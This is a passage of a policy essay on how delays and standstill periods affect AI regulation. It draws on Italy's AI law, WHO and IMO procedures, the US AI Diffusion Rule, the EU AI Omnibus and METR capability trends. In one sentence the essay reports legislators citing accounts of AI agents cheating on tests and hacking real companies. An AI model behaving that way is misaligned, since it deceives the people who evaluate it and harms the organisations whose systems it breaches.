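| Marking AI content | Visible "IA" mark, plus a way for users to declare AI in uploads | Parliament deleted the article | Yes |
| Data centres | Public bodies should favour suppliers that keep "critical" data in Italy | Public bodies may favour suppliers that keep "strategic" data in Italy | Yes |
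| Meaning of "AI model" | Italy's own definition, broader than the EU's | The AI Act's definition | No |
| AI in health care | Patients learn of its use, its benefits and how it reaches decisions | Patients have a right to know of its use | No |
| AI in the courts | Only for organising work and for legal research | Judges must make every decision on law, facts and evidence themselves | No |

Agrati thinks the Senate's most important change was deleting the marking article, and she attributes the deletion to the opinion. The AI Act already required disclosure of AI-made content, and Italy's version was stricter. She is less satisfied with the change on data centres, because a public body that "may" favour Italian sites can still discriminate against French ones.

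JD Supra's *AI Watch* reports that parliament changed the definition after the Commission noted that it did not match the AI Act. But Burelli explains that the detailed opinion didn't contest the definition, because it was not formally a technical rule. Both accounts could be right if the Commission raised the point in separate comments, which don't extend the wait.

The opinion probably mattered more than the delay. The Commission had warned that it might take Italy to court if the final law ignored its objections, and Burelli predicted in February 2025 that parliament would give way on the two contested provisions. Parliament or the courts might have corrected some of this anyway. Some members had already proposed extending the preference for Italian data centres to those elsewhere in the EU, and judges would have had to apply the AI Act over a conflicting Italian law. But by then, broadcasters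 might have paid for a marking system they didn't need.

The Senate also added an article that lets the government regulate the data, algorithms and mathematical methods used to train AI systems. This is the closest the law comes to a training rule. A decree under this article that set technical requirements for AI products or services would count as a new draft, so Italy would have to notify it and wait again.

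### Opting out of global health rules

The International Health Regulations are binding rules on how countries detect, report and respond to disease outbreaks. The assembly of the World Health Organization (WHO) can amend them, and an amendment then binds every country that does not reject it by a deadline. The South Centre (2025), an intergovernmental research organisation, explains that the WHO's new Pandemic Agreement, by contrast, cannot take effect until countries ratify it.

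Countries used to have 18 months to reject an amendment to the International Health Regulations, and amendments took effect after 24 months. In 2022 the World Health Assembly cut these periods to 10 and 12 months, after the United States proposed the change. The new text, published in the Canada Treaty Series as *Amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024), lets a country that can't change its own laws in time declare this and take up to another year. The old periods applied to the reform itself, so the shorter periods agreed in May 2022 didn't take effect until 31 May 2024. Any country that rejected the reform kept the old periods.

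The shorter deadline applied to the next set of amendments, which the assembly adopted on 1 June 2024. The WHO's Director-General formally notified governments of them on 19 September. Countries had until 19 July 2025 to object, according to a British government answer published by UK Parliament, and the amendments took effect that September for those that did not object. The United States rejected them on 18 July, and a few other countries also rejected them.

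In a joint statement, the US health department (HHS) and the State Department complained that the amendments gave the WHO too much influence over national policy, used vague terms and had received too little public input. By then, the United States had changed presidents since the negotiations. The ten months had begun seven weeks before a presidential election and ended six months after the inauguration. In the bargaining formula, this is the risk that a rule-maker loses power during the wait, and it arose without any country having to ask for a delay.

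The episode also suggests that a deadline can have some force even when no court enforces it. The United States was already leaving the WHO, but HHS pointed out that the amendments would still have become binding. The United States could have ignored them, but it sent a formal rejection in time. This is weak evidence, because rejecting the amendments took one notification and carried no penalty. If rejection had meant losing access to foreign disease data, for example, the choice would have shown more about how seriously the United States took the rules.

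A rejection affects only the country that makes it, so the United States could not delay the amendments for Britain. This suits rules on outbreaks fairly well, because Britain still benefits when Brazil reports a new virus promptly, whatever the United States does.

This opt-out procedure would work much less well for a limit on AI training. Suppose an international body lowers the limit from 10²⁵ to 10²⁴ FLOP and gives countries ten months to reject the change. If the United States rejects it in the last week, Chinese companies must obey the lower limit while their main competitors continue under the old one. China would expect this and send its own rejection first, or at least have one ready. The agreement could let the change take effect only if neither country rejects it, but then each would have a veto, as in MIRI's draft agreement.

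### The shipping adjournment

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that regulates shipping, has 176 member states. In April 2025 they approved a draft of the Net-Zero Framework, which would make ships use progressively cleaner fuel and charge them for emissions above a limit. According to PortNews' *IMO postpones vote on global shipping emissions rules until at least 2027* (2026), the framework would apply to large ocean-going ships, which produce more than 85% of the industry's emissions. Governments met again that October to decide whether to adopt it.

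Before governments could vote on the charge, the United States threatened sanctions and visa restrictions against countries that supported it, according to Head Topics' *IMO delays global shipping emissions fee decision until next year*. President Trump wrote on social media that his country would not stand for a "Global Green New Scam Tax on Shipping", The Straits Times' *Moment of truth for maritime industry at London meet* reports. The United States aimed some of the threats at Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands, where many owners register their ships, according to a Financial Times report cited in Blueconomy's *Shipping, l’Imo rinvia ancora la tassa globale sulle emissioni delle navi*. Saudi Arabia then proposed adjourning for a year, and governments agreed by 57 votes to 49, with 21 abstentions.

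The adjournment needed only a simple majority, while adopting the framework would have taken two-thirds of those voting. If governments had voted the same way on the framework, it would have failed with 46%. Its opponents chose to delay it anyway, probably because a delay was easier for other governments to support. A small country that feared American sanctions but wanted money from the new charge could vote to adjourn without rejecting a plan it had approved in April.

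For most of the following year the framework seemed to have survived. The United States and several oil producers tried to weaken it in talks that ended in early September 2026, but it came through largely intact, according to Schuler's *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks* (2026). Nearly 1,400 people registered for the late November talks, but five days of negotiations produced no agreed text. Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week* (2026) reports that several delegations now argued that the treaty the framework would amend doesn't allow compulsory payments.

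The IMO had set aside 4 December 2026 to resume the adjourned session and hold the vote. On 30 November it gave that day to its regular environment committee instead, so the session stayed adjourned. By 3 December governments were preparing to reopen key parts of the framework, according to *IMO Net-Zero Framework Faces Major Overhaul as Climate Talks Stall Again* (Schuler, 2026). The committee finished on 4 December without a deal, and talks will continue in April and October 2027.

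MarineLink's *IMO Talks End Without Decision on Shipping Carbon Price*, a Reuters report, puts the earliest possible start of a carbon price at 2029 and the first year ships might have to comply at 2030. Under the 2025 plan, the most polluting ships would have started cutting emissions in 2028. The one-year adjournment has therefore already delayed compliance by about two years, and the final delay may be longer.

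Most of the extra delay came from how the adjournment was meant to end. When the EU's standstill runs out, the government can adopt its rule without anyone's approval. The IMO's session could resume only if the committee confirmed that it wanted to, and the framework would still have needed two-thirds of the votes. Supporters therefore had to win two more decisions, and although the adjournment had an end date, opponents could in practice keep renewing it by preventing an agreement.

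The losing side could do little. Tuvalu's transport minister, Simon Kofe, said his country would consider going to the International Court of Justice, but a court is unlikely to order governments to adopt a rule they haven't agreed on. The adjournment didn't affect regional rules. The EU already makes shipping companies pay for emissions on voyages to its ports, and from 2027 the companies must surrender allowances for all the emissions the scheme covers. Delaying an international rule on AI would similarly leave the EU's AI Act and California's S.B. 53 in force, so companies would face different duties in different places for longer.

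### Who could enforce a delay between the United States and China?

Suppose the United States and China agree to the same limit on training, and each promises 90 days' notice before changing its own rules. Either country could have refused to sign and can still leave, and no judge has authority over both.

Some breaches of that promise would not hurt the other country. If Washington lowered its limit without waiting, American companies would have to train smaller models, but Chinese companies would lose nothing and Beijing would have no reason to complain. If Washington raised its limit without waiting, American companies would get a head start. The delay would therefore matter mostly for loosening rules, whereas the EU's standstill mainly holds up restrictions. However, Beijing might well want the 90 days if a restriction were aimed at China, such as an order to cut off foreign users.

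National courts could partly enforce a delay. Congress could provide that no increase in the American limit has legal effect until 90 days after notice to China. American judges regularly strike down agency rules that skip a required procedure. Because companies would welcome a higher limit, Congress would also have to give somebody else the right to sue. Chinese courts, however, answer to the Communist Party and are very unlikely to overrule the central government on a matter of national strategy. The same clause would therefore bind the United States more tightly than China, which would make it hard to get through the US Senate.

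The International Court of Justice would treat the two countries equally, but it can hear a case only if both have consented. The United States withdrew its general consent in the 1980s, and China has none in force. They could consent in the agreement itself, but a judgment often takes years, and a 90-day promise would be long out of date by then. A country can ask the UN Security Council to enforce a judgment, but both countries have a veto there. In 1986, the United States vetoed a resolution calling on it to comply with a judgment in favour of Nicaragua.

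Smaller countries might try to enforce the delay together. A few have leverage, since the most advanced chips come largely from Taiwan and the machines for making them from the Netherlands. But the IMO vote is a discouraging precedent, because the most powerful country threatened the others. Taiwan also relies on American military support, so it would find it hard to punish the United States for starting a training run six weeks early.

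That leaves the two countries to enforce the delay against each other. Each would wait because it expected the other to stop waiting if it broke the rule. This works only if each can detect a breach in time to respond. Suppose an American company starts a forbidden run on 1 March, the run needs 90 days, and inspectors at the data centre notice it on 10 March. China then has until the end of May to protest, demand a halt or start a run of its own. If the inspectors only learn of the run when the company releases the model, it is too late for China to have it halted.

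Mutual enforcement has two serious weaknesses. First, China's most credible response to a forbidden American training run is to do one of its own, which would end the agreement. Beijing might therefore overlook a small breach, and Washington might count on that. Second, inspectors could probably detect a training run that occupies a huge data centre for three months, but not a company quietly using a finished model to speed up its own research. A delay on training rules may therefore be easier to enforce than a delay on release rules that also cover use inside a company.

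A deadline like the one in the health regulations could help a little. Once both countries had agreed a new limit, each could write it into national law with a fixed starting date, so that it took effect unless the government publicly rejected it first. Neither could then let the change lapse through inaction, as happened to the vote on shipping. A government could still refuse, but the other would know before its own companies were bound.

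The agreement would also need to require notice of withdrawal at least as long as the 90-day delay, and keep the limit in force until the notice ran out. If a country could withdraw at a week's notice, it could avoid the delay by withdrawing and then changing its limit. Even with this rule, the other country could not force the withdrawing country to wait, but would have up to three months' warning, provided that its inspectors still had access.

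## Do delays improve rules, or mainly help those who oppose them?

A waiting period is only worth enforcing if it improves the rules. The two best-known delays in AI regulation so far show little sign of that. An American rule on exporting AI chips and models allowed 120 days between publication and compliance, and a new administration dropped it two days before companies had to comply. The EU postponed its requirements for high-risk AI systems by a year or more because technical standards weren't ready, and left the core requirements largely unchanged. In both cases the rule-makers delayed their own rules, so neither is a perfect test of delay by an outside body.

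### What each side expects from a delay

The case for delay is that it can expose mistakes and bring in people the regulator never consulted, such as researchers at a university laboratory that can't afford a compliance lawyer. Some governments also hurry to avoid scrutiny, for example when a minister has slipped in an exemption for a donor's company.

The case against delays is that a rule's opponents can have more reason to use the extra time than the people it benefits. Suppose a testing duty would cost one developer $100 million and would be worth $20 to each of ten million people, or $200 million in all. If three months of lobbying would raise the chance of repeal from 10% to 30%, the developer should be willing to spend up to $20 million on it. The public would lose $40 million on average, but that is only $4 per person, so hardly anyone would lobby to keep the rule.

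Delay also leaves companies unsure which law to prepare for, and a company that prepares early can lose money to a rival that waits and hopes for repeal. Meanwhile, the public goes without the protection the rule was meant to give. Competing companies or countries may also use the delay to get ahead.

The two cases are compatible. The same three-month delay can give reviewers time to find a bad definition and opponents time to run a lobbying campaign, so the question is how often each happens.

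### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export-control office, published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion on 15 January 2025, five days before President Biden left office. The framework extended export licensing of advanced AI chips worldwide. It also controlled the export of model weights for the first time, covering closed models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more.

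The rule sorted countries into three tiers. Taiwan and 17 close allies had unrestricted access to chips, about 120 other countries had capped access, and China, Russia, Iran and North Korea were among those barred, according to Finance News Network's *Trump to scrap Biden-era AI chip export curbs*. A buyer in the middle tier could import up to 1,700 Nvidia H100 chips without a licence. Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules* explains that buyers who had not passed a security check could get a combined 50,000 chips per country, or 100,000 if their government signed an agreement with Washington.

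BIS issued all this as an interim final rule, which an agency puts into law first and may revise after hearing comments. Exporters had 120 days before they had to comply with most of it, and 365 days for a few provisions (BIS, 2025). The next administration would control about 115 of the 120 days. Gina Raimondo, the outgoing Commerce Secretary, hoped it would use that time to listen to experts, companies and partner countries, and said she expected it to make changes, according to Nextgov's *Commerce announces new export control on US AI products* (2025). She called the 120 days a very long comment period, and The Washington Times (2025) noted that such periods often last one to two months.

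Chip sellers and cloud companies attacked the rule at once. Finkle argued in *NVIDIA Statement on the Biden Administration’s Misguided ‘AI Diffusion’ Rule* that America leads in computing because the government has not dictated how companies design and sell mainstream computers. Ken Glueck of Oracle accused the government of "extreme regulatory overreach", according to the trade publication CIO Dive. He also complained that the middle tier put Israel in the same group as Yemen. In April, seven Republican senators asked the new Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, to scrap the rule, because they thought it would drive foreign buyers to cheap Chinese chips.

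Not every AI company agreed. Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) strongly supported the rule and asked the administration to keep and strengthen it, to limit China's access to computing power and reduce smuggling. Anthropic uses chips to develop models and does not sell chips, so the rule threatened its rivals in China more than its own revenue. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, took a middle position, arguing that officials should keep some version of the country tiers but make a series of changes.

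By May the government had the feedback a comment period is supposed to produce, including a specific complaint about the tiers, a case for repair and a case for going further. The official docket listed 67 comments shortly after the deadline. Officials were reportedly considering changes, such as cutting the licence-free limit from 1,700 chips to 500 or replacing the tiers with agreements between governments.

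They made none of these changes. On 13 May, BIS told exporters in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it later. BIS said the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and offended dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Companies had been making these objections since January.

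The 120-day delay therefore ended the rule instead of correcting it, although the election probably mattered more. The new administration could have stopped enforcing the rule in February even if exporters had already been complying. But the delay made the rule easier to drop, because no company had yet had to build a compliance system around it, and no foreign government had spent months meeting its conditions and wanted that effort to count. In the bargaining formula, this is a case with a very high risk that the rule would die during the delay.

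### Eighteen months without a replacement

The May 2025 announcement did not repeal the rule, which was still legally in effect a year later, according to *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive for Congress. Commerce had told GAO in January 2026 that it had not yet taken the steps needed to rescind or replace the rule.

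When BIS promised not to enforce the Diffusion Rule, some exporters apparently couldn't tell whether the promise also covered an older licence requirement. Since November 2023, companies had needed a licence to sell advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, even if the chips were going to Malaysia. The Diffusion Rule moved part of that requirement to a different section of the regulations. On 31 May 2026 BIS issued guidance saying the promise did not cover the older requirement, according to the National Law Review's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* (2026).

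By then many chips may have gone to the wrong buyers. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, claimed that foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies had been buying Nvidia's Blackwell chips, "very likely at scale", and thought the existing framework had let them do so without a licence. NewsX's *Why US Suddenly Blocked Nvidia AI Chips From Reaching Chinese Firms Worldwide* (2026) reported that one industry source guessed the number at hundreds of thousands, but nobody has published a count. Lawyers cited in Liu's *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* (2026) saw the guidance as more a clarification than a new curb. If they are right, such sales were already illegal, and the harm came from confusion about the law.

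BIS formally rescinded most of the Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026, in a new interim final rule aimed mainly at Chinese companies that rent American chips in foreign data centres. The table shows what happened to the main provisions.

| Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | After 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Three tiers of countries, with caps for about 120 of them | Removed; exporters need licences for about 45 countries, and for Chinese-headquartered buyers anywhere |
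| Licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models | Removed |
| No licence for small orders, up to 1,700 H100 chips | Removed; a new control begins when a data centre gives companies from China and similar countries access to the equivalent of about 750 H100s |
| Worldwide reach over chips made abroad with American technology | Kept |
| Exception for chip manufacturing | Kept |

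Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms the last two rows. The two figures in the third row limit different things, but WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) expects the new threshold to cover more companies than the old one would have. The administration that denounced the Diffusion Rule as overreach has thus written a stricter rule on this point. That might count as a correction, but there is little reason to credit the comments of spring 2025, because the change came eighteen months after the 120 days had ended and BIS justified it as a way to close a loophole in remote access.

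The government gave exporters 120 days before the restrictions would bind them, but in May 2025 it lifted the restrictions by press release with no waiting period. GAO concluded that the promise not to enforce them was a rule under the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to send new rules to Congress before they take effect. Commerce argued that it had only described how it would use its own discretion. A body that could delay only formal changes to regulations could not have delayed this decision, because it was an instruction to enforcement staff.

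### Europe postpones its high-risk duties

The EU's case looks more like an honest attempt to fix a problem. Under the AI Act, a provider of a high-risk system, such as hiring software, must manage risks, check the quality of its data, keep records and arrange for human oversight. The Act states these duties in general terms, and Europe's standards bodies were supposed to turn them into technical standards. A provider that followed the standards could presume it was obeying the law.

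The standards were late. Companies could have complied without them, but each would have had to work out for itself what terms such as "appropriate" accuracy meant for its product, which would have been expensive for a small company. The AI Omnibus of July 2026 moved the dates as follows.

| High-risk systems | Old date | New date | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used in listed areas such as hiring, credit and education | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
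| Built into regulated products such as medical devices and toys | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

Businesses had pressed for a pause for at least a year. In July 2025 the heads of more than forty European companies, including Airbus, ASML and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. That same month, a Commission spokesman ruled out any pause. In September Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, called the Act a "source of uncertainty" and said the EU should delay the Act's next stage until people better understood the drawbacks, according to Board Agenda, a magazine for company directors. In November the Commission proposed a postponement.

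More than a hundred civil society groups and trade unions objected to the wider package that contained the delay, which they saw as a rollback of digital rights. They complained that it would leave people unprotected for months. For example, if hiring software unfairly rejects someone in October 2026, its provider has not had to meet the Act's high-risk duties, though data protection and discrimination law still apply. Some of the lost protection is permanent, because the Act exempts most high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless the provider significantly changes their design. A company that launches a system in mid-2027 can now sell it for years without meeting duties that would have covered it under the old date.

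Parliament and the Council passed the AI Act in 2024, and they also passed the Omnibus that imposed this delay. They could have amended or repealed the duties instead, so the postponement is weak evidence of how a body that can only delay would behave. It is better evidence of what happens during a delay. Here the extra time is meant to let standards bodies finish their work, and companies will be able to use the result.

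However, companies supply many of the experts who write these standards, and some of the same companies benefit if the duties start late. The Commission's proposal would have increased the incentive to work slowly, because it tied the start of the duties to a finding that the standards and other support were ready, and used the dates in the table only as a final limit. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead, which removes most of that incentive unless companies expect the legislators to postpone the duties again in 2027. The legislators will find it hard to dispel that expectation because they have already postponed the duties once.

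The postponement did not prevent uncertainty either, because it took effect only six days before the first duties were due to start. In the spring of 2026, a company selling hiring software had to decide whether to pay for a compliance system it might not need until the end of 2027. A company that bet on the Omnibus saved the money that a cautious one spent. American exporters had faced the same gamble a year earlier. If this keeps happening, companies will learn to wait until the last week to prepare for AI rules, and a council with the power to delay every new threshold could have the same effect.

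### What American reviewers do with the time

Two AI cases are too few to show how often delay improves a rule, but the United States has delayed thousands of other regulations. Since the 1980s, agencies have sent drafts of their important rules to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), a small White House office that checks their costs and benefits and circulates them to other departments. A 1993 executive order gives OIRA 90 days for most reviews and allows extensions.

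In 2013, Curtis Copeland studied how long OIRA's reviews took for the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal agency that studies government procedure. He used OIRA's records and interviewed senior staff at eleven departments and agencies. Reviews averaged 51 days from 1994 to 2011, 79 days in 2012, and 140 days for those completed in the first half of 2013. Some staff told him that the White House had held back costly or controversial rules until after the November 2012 election.

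That finding weakens the hope that reviewers will use extra time to look for errors. Some drafts waited in 2012 because delay suited the president, who was the agencies' superior rather than an opponent of their rules, and not because the drafts had become much harder to review. A council independent of the government wouldn't share the president's motive for delay, though it might have others.

Outsiders can meet OIRA's staff during a review. Rena Steinzor and colleagues at the Center for Progressive Reform, a group that favours stronger regulation, counted 5,759 appearances at such meetings between October 2001 and June 2011. Industry accounted for 65% of them, about five times the share of public interest groups. The count supports the claim that organised interests make more use of a delay, as we would expect from the $4 example. It doesn't show that they got what they wanted, or that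 what they wanted was bad for the public, since a chemical company, for example, may know better than anyone that a proposed test won't work.

OIRA has already handled one AI rule in this way. Commerce sent it a draft replacement for the Diffusion Rule in late February 2026, and in March the entry disappeared from the public tracking system without explanation. Tom's Hardware reports that an official told Reuters the proposal had never got past an early draft. Other departments may have found a serious flaw, or somebody may have lobbied against a plan that would have made large foreign buyers invest in American data centres. Making any delaying body publish its reasons would help outsiders tell the difference.

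The Congressional Review Act imposes a simpler wait. A rule with large economic effects cannot take effect until 60 days after Congress receives it or the government publishes it, whichever is later. Some of the Act's sponsors wanted Congress to be able to reject a rule before companies spent money complying. GAO's *Congressional Review Act* (2026) covers all 462 such rules issued during the Biden administration. Agencies set an effective date that was too early for 119 of them, about a quarter, without claiming an exception. They allowed less than 30 days for 43 of those. They claimed an exception for another 82 rules, most often because of an emergency.

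Agencies can do this without being stopped in court because most courts read the Act as barring judges from enforcing it. Under the EU's standstill, by contrast, a judge must ignore a rule that a government adopted too early. Some of the agencies' breaches were unintentional. The House and Senate still require paper copies, and officials at all four agencies that GAO interviewed had trouble working out which day counted as receipt.

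Since 1996, members of Congress have introduced hundreds of resolutions under the Act, and Congress has overturned 42 rules. A resolution needs the president's signature or enough votes to override his veto. A president rarely agrees to cancel his own administration's work, so Congress overturned nearly all of the 42 soon after the White House changed parties. Congress can only cancel a rule under the Act, not repair it, and the agency may not then issue a substantially similar one without a new law. The 60 days may lead an agency to take more care beforehand, but GAO did not try to measure that. The record does show that opponents occasionally use the Act soon after winning an election, much as in the Diffusion case.

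### Does procedure slow rulemaking down?

Adding a review step may do little harm if existing steps barely slow agencies, but many American lawyers think they slow agencies a lot. In 1992 the law professor Thomas McGarity argued that rulemaking had "ossified" because courts, presidents and Congress had each added requirements, until agencies took years to finish a rule or avoided making rules at all.

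Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee tested whether procedural requirements seriously slow rulemaking, a problem known as ossification. In a 2010 study, they modelled how long thousands of federal rules, spanning more than twenty years, took to get from proposal to final form. Rules subject to extra procedures did not generally take much longer. Some procedures were associated with faster completion, although that effect could fade or reverse as more time passed. In a 2012 study, they examined Interior Department rules from 1950 to 1990, a period when procedural requirements multiplied, and found only mixed and fairly weak evidence that ossification was serious or widespread.

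Richard Pierce, another law professor, replied that year that ossification is real but affects a small class of costly, contested rules, and that Interior makes few of them. An average over hundreds of routine rules, such as those on hunting seasons, would hide a handful that took a decade. The first study also measures time from the proposal, so it misses the extra year an agency may spend preparing a rule when it expects a hard review, as well as every rule the agency gave up on.

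Both sides may be right about different rules. A correction to an incident-reporting form would probably pass through an extra review easily. A new compute threshold that costs a few very rich companies a lot is closer to the kind of rule Pierce had in mind. The Yackees' results offer limited reassurance about such rules, and neither study measured whether the slower rules were better.

### The racing argument

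Some legislators who write AI laws expect AI to advance faster than government can act. On 3 September 2026, five state legislators behind the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois asked the leading AI companies to agree on a joint plan to slow down, with outsiders checking that the companies kept to it (Gounardes, Bores and colleagues, 2026, *Lawmakers Behind Strictest US AI Laws Urge Tech Companies to Slow Down*). They cited reports of AI agents cheating on tests and hacking real companies, and said that coordinated efforts to pace development were probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. They did not see such a plan as a replacement for law.

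If they are right, a council that delays a stricter rule slows an already slow process. The companies keep training models during the three months, and each has a reason to hurry because a rival might release a more capable model before the rule applies to either of them.

The usual reply is that a rushed rule may not last. If a court strikes it down or the next government repeals it, the public waits longer than if the rule-maker had taken more care. The November 2026 export rule may be an example. It took effect on the day it was published, although companies have until 19 January 2027 to comment. BIS had previously advised that its regulations did not cover renting out computing power, and it had supported a bill, which Congress never passed, to give it authority over remote access. WilmerHale therefore questions whether BIS has the legal power to impose every part of the rule. A court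 challenge would be difficult because Congress has exempted export controls from most ordinary judicial review, but companies could still use the doubt to argue against the rule, and a later administration could use it as an excuse for repeal.

Waiting would also have had a drawback, since a Chinese company could have used 60 days' notice to rush more American chips into Malaysian data centres before the rule began. BIS instead applied the rule at once, gave data centres already serving such companies 90 days to get a licence, and asked for comments afterwards. Where companies can stockpile what a rule will restrict, applying the rule first and taking comments later seems better than starting with a delay.

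A delay shortens the time a rule protects the public, so it must make the rule more likely to survive to make up for the loss. Suppose a rule will need replacing after 24 months, and a rule that fails does so before it has protected anyone. A three-month delay leaves 21 months of protection. If the rule has a 70% chance of surviving without the delay, it needs at least an 80% chance with it to give the public the same expected protection, since 0.7 × 24 and 0.8 × 21 both equal 16.8 months. A delay could plausibly add ten points if the council found a legal flaw that would have led a court to strike down the rule. It would add nothing if the threat were an election, and the Diffusion Rule's 120-day delay did not protect it from one.

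California probably has the best example of a delay put to good use, though it began with a veto. After Governor Newsom rejected S.B. 1047, he asked a group of academics to advise the state on frontier AI. S.B. 53 followed much of the advice on transparency and incident reporting in their June 2025 report. It also dropped the earlier bill's requirement that developers be able to fully shut down their models, which supporters of that bill can reasonably call a concession to industry rather than an improvement. But the group had a question to answer and had to publish its answer, so legislators had something new to work with when they tried again. The new administration also received plenty of advice during the exporters' 120 days, but nothing obliged it to respond.

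## How long should a delay last when AI systems change within months?

After a three-month delay, a rule on frontier AI may govern models that didn't exist when the regulator wrote it. The same delay would matter little for a rule on ladders, because ladders will be much the same three months later. The best length for a delay depends on how fast reviewers find mistakes in the rule compared with how fast harm builds up without it, and AI progress can affect both.

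### Converting months into AI progress

METR, a nonprofit, publishes the best-known measure of how fast AI models are improving. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and has each model attempt the same tasks. Models tend to fail more often on tasks that take people longer, so METR can fit a curve to each model's results. A model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives it a 50% chance of success. A model with a two-hour horizon has about an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours, and it usually finishes several times faster than the person. As METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, this doesn't mean that the model can work alone for two hours.

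*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, and Anthropic each estimated a shorter doubling time of about four months. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements using longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that the best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months.

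If the horizon doubles every D months, it grows by a factor of 2^(T/D) during a delay of T months. The table shows the growth for three doubling times.

| Delay | Doubling every 7 months | Every 4 months | Every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.1 times | 1.2 times | 1.2 times |
| 3 months | 1.3 times | 1.7 times | 1.8 times |
| 6 months | 1.8 times | 2.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 12 months | 3.3 times | 8 times | 10 times |

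Suppose the best model has a 40-hour horizon when the council starts a delay. If the horizon doubles every four months, it would be about 67 hours after three months and 320 hours, or eight working weeks, after a year. A year is roughly the delay that a Swedish minority or the House of Lords can impose.

Delays also mean that the rules in force are based on older evidence. Suppose a regulator sets a new threshold every six months, using the evidence available that day. If each threshold takes effect immediately, the evidence behind the one in force is three months old on average. Delaying every update by three months raises that average to six months. After six months, the newest models have a horizon nearly three times as long as that of the models the regulator studied.

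The effect of a delay can be calculated more directly for a compute threshold. At the rate that Scher and colleagues cite, the computation needed for a given capability falls by about a quarter in three months. After a three-month delay, a developer could therefore achieve with 7.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP what took 10²⁵ FLOP when the regulator chose the threshold. A regulator that knew the delay would last three months could allow for this by initially setting the threshold a quarter lower. It couldn't do that if the delay might last anywhere between a week and a year.

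### How reliable is the conversion?

METR can measure a model's ability only if the model fails some of its tasks, and by early 2026 the best models were solving some of the hardest. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. In May METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. The longer tasks in the November update should make long horizons easier to measure, but the working-week figure is only a few weeks old.

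The method has held up reasonably well. METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January, and its new time-horizon estimates for 14 models mostly fell within the old margins of error. However, the same proportional increase in time horizon can represent different amounts of progress. The statistician William Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 models on 228 tasks. He found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside the range from 2 to 30 minutes, difficulty rose fairly evenly with each doubling of human time. Doublings at today's horizon lengths are therefore easier to compare with one another than with some of the earlier ones.

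Other measures rise more steadily. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines many tests into one score. Epoch estimates that the best score has risen about 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version shows a rise of 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian technology site iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). At these rates, the score rises about four points in three months. This may be the same trend as the 1.7-fold increase in the horizon, though it sounds less dramatic. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reports a rule of thumb that five index points correspond to one doubling of the horizon at 80% success. At 14 to 16.4 points a year, the horizon would double every 3.7 to 4.3 months.

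Naam himself thinks such measures exaggerate what AI can do in real work. Using data the companies have published about their own research, he estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of only about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on benchmarks are 41 times longer for Google and 33 times longer for OpenAI. He also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October than expected from the benchmark trend. If he is right, a three-month delay covers less progress than the table suggests.

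Figures in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) can also be read as showing faster change. The agents' estimated success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours it rose from 13% to 35%. The agents therefore did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, so the length of task they could complete about a quarter of the time had more than doubled in seven months. But OpenAI warned that researchers may also have changed which tasks they gave the agents.

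The pace of AI progress may change. METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that the company was improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). METR thought the figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. If the whole industry doubled its present pace, a three-month delay would cover as much progress as a six-month delay does now.

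A legislature could guard against that by making the maximum delay expire every two years unless legislators vote to renew it. It could also define the delay by AI progress instead of months, for example by ending it when the best model's horizon has grown by half. But with an interval as wide as 5 to 66 hours, nobody would know when the delay had ended. A developer could end it early by publishing a strong result, or prolong it by keeping its best model private.

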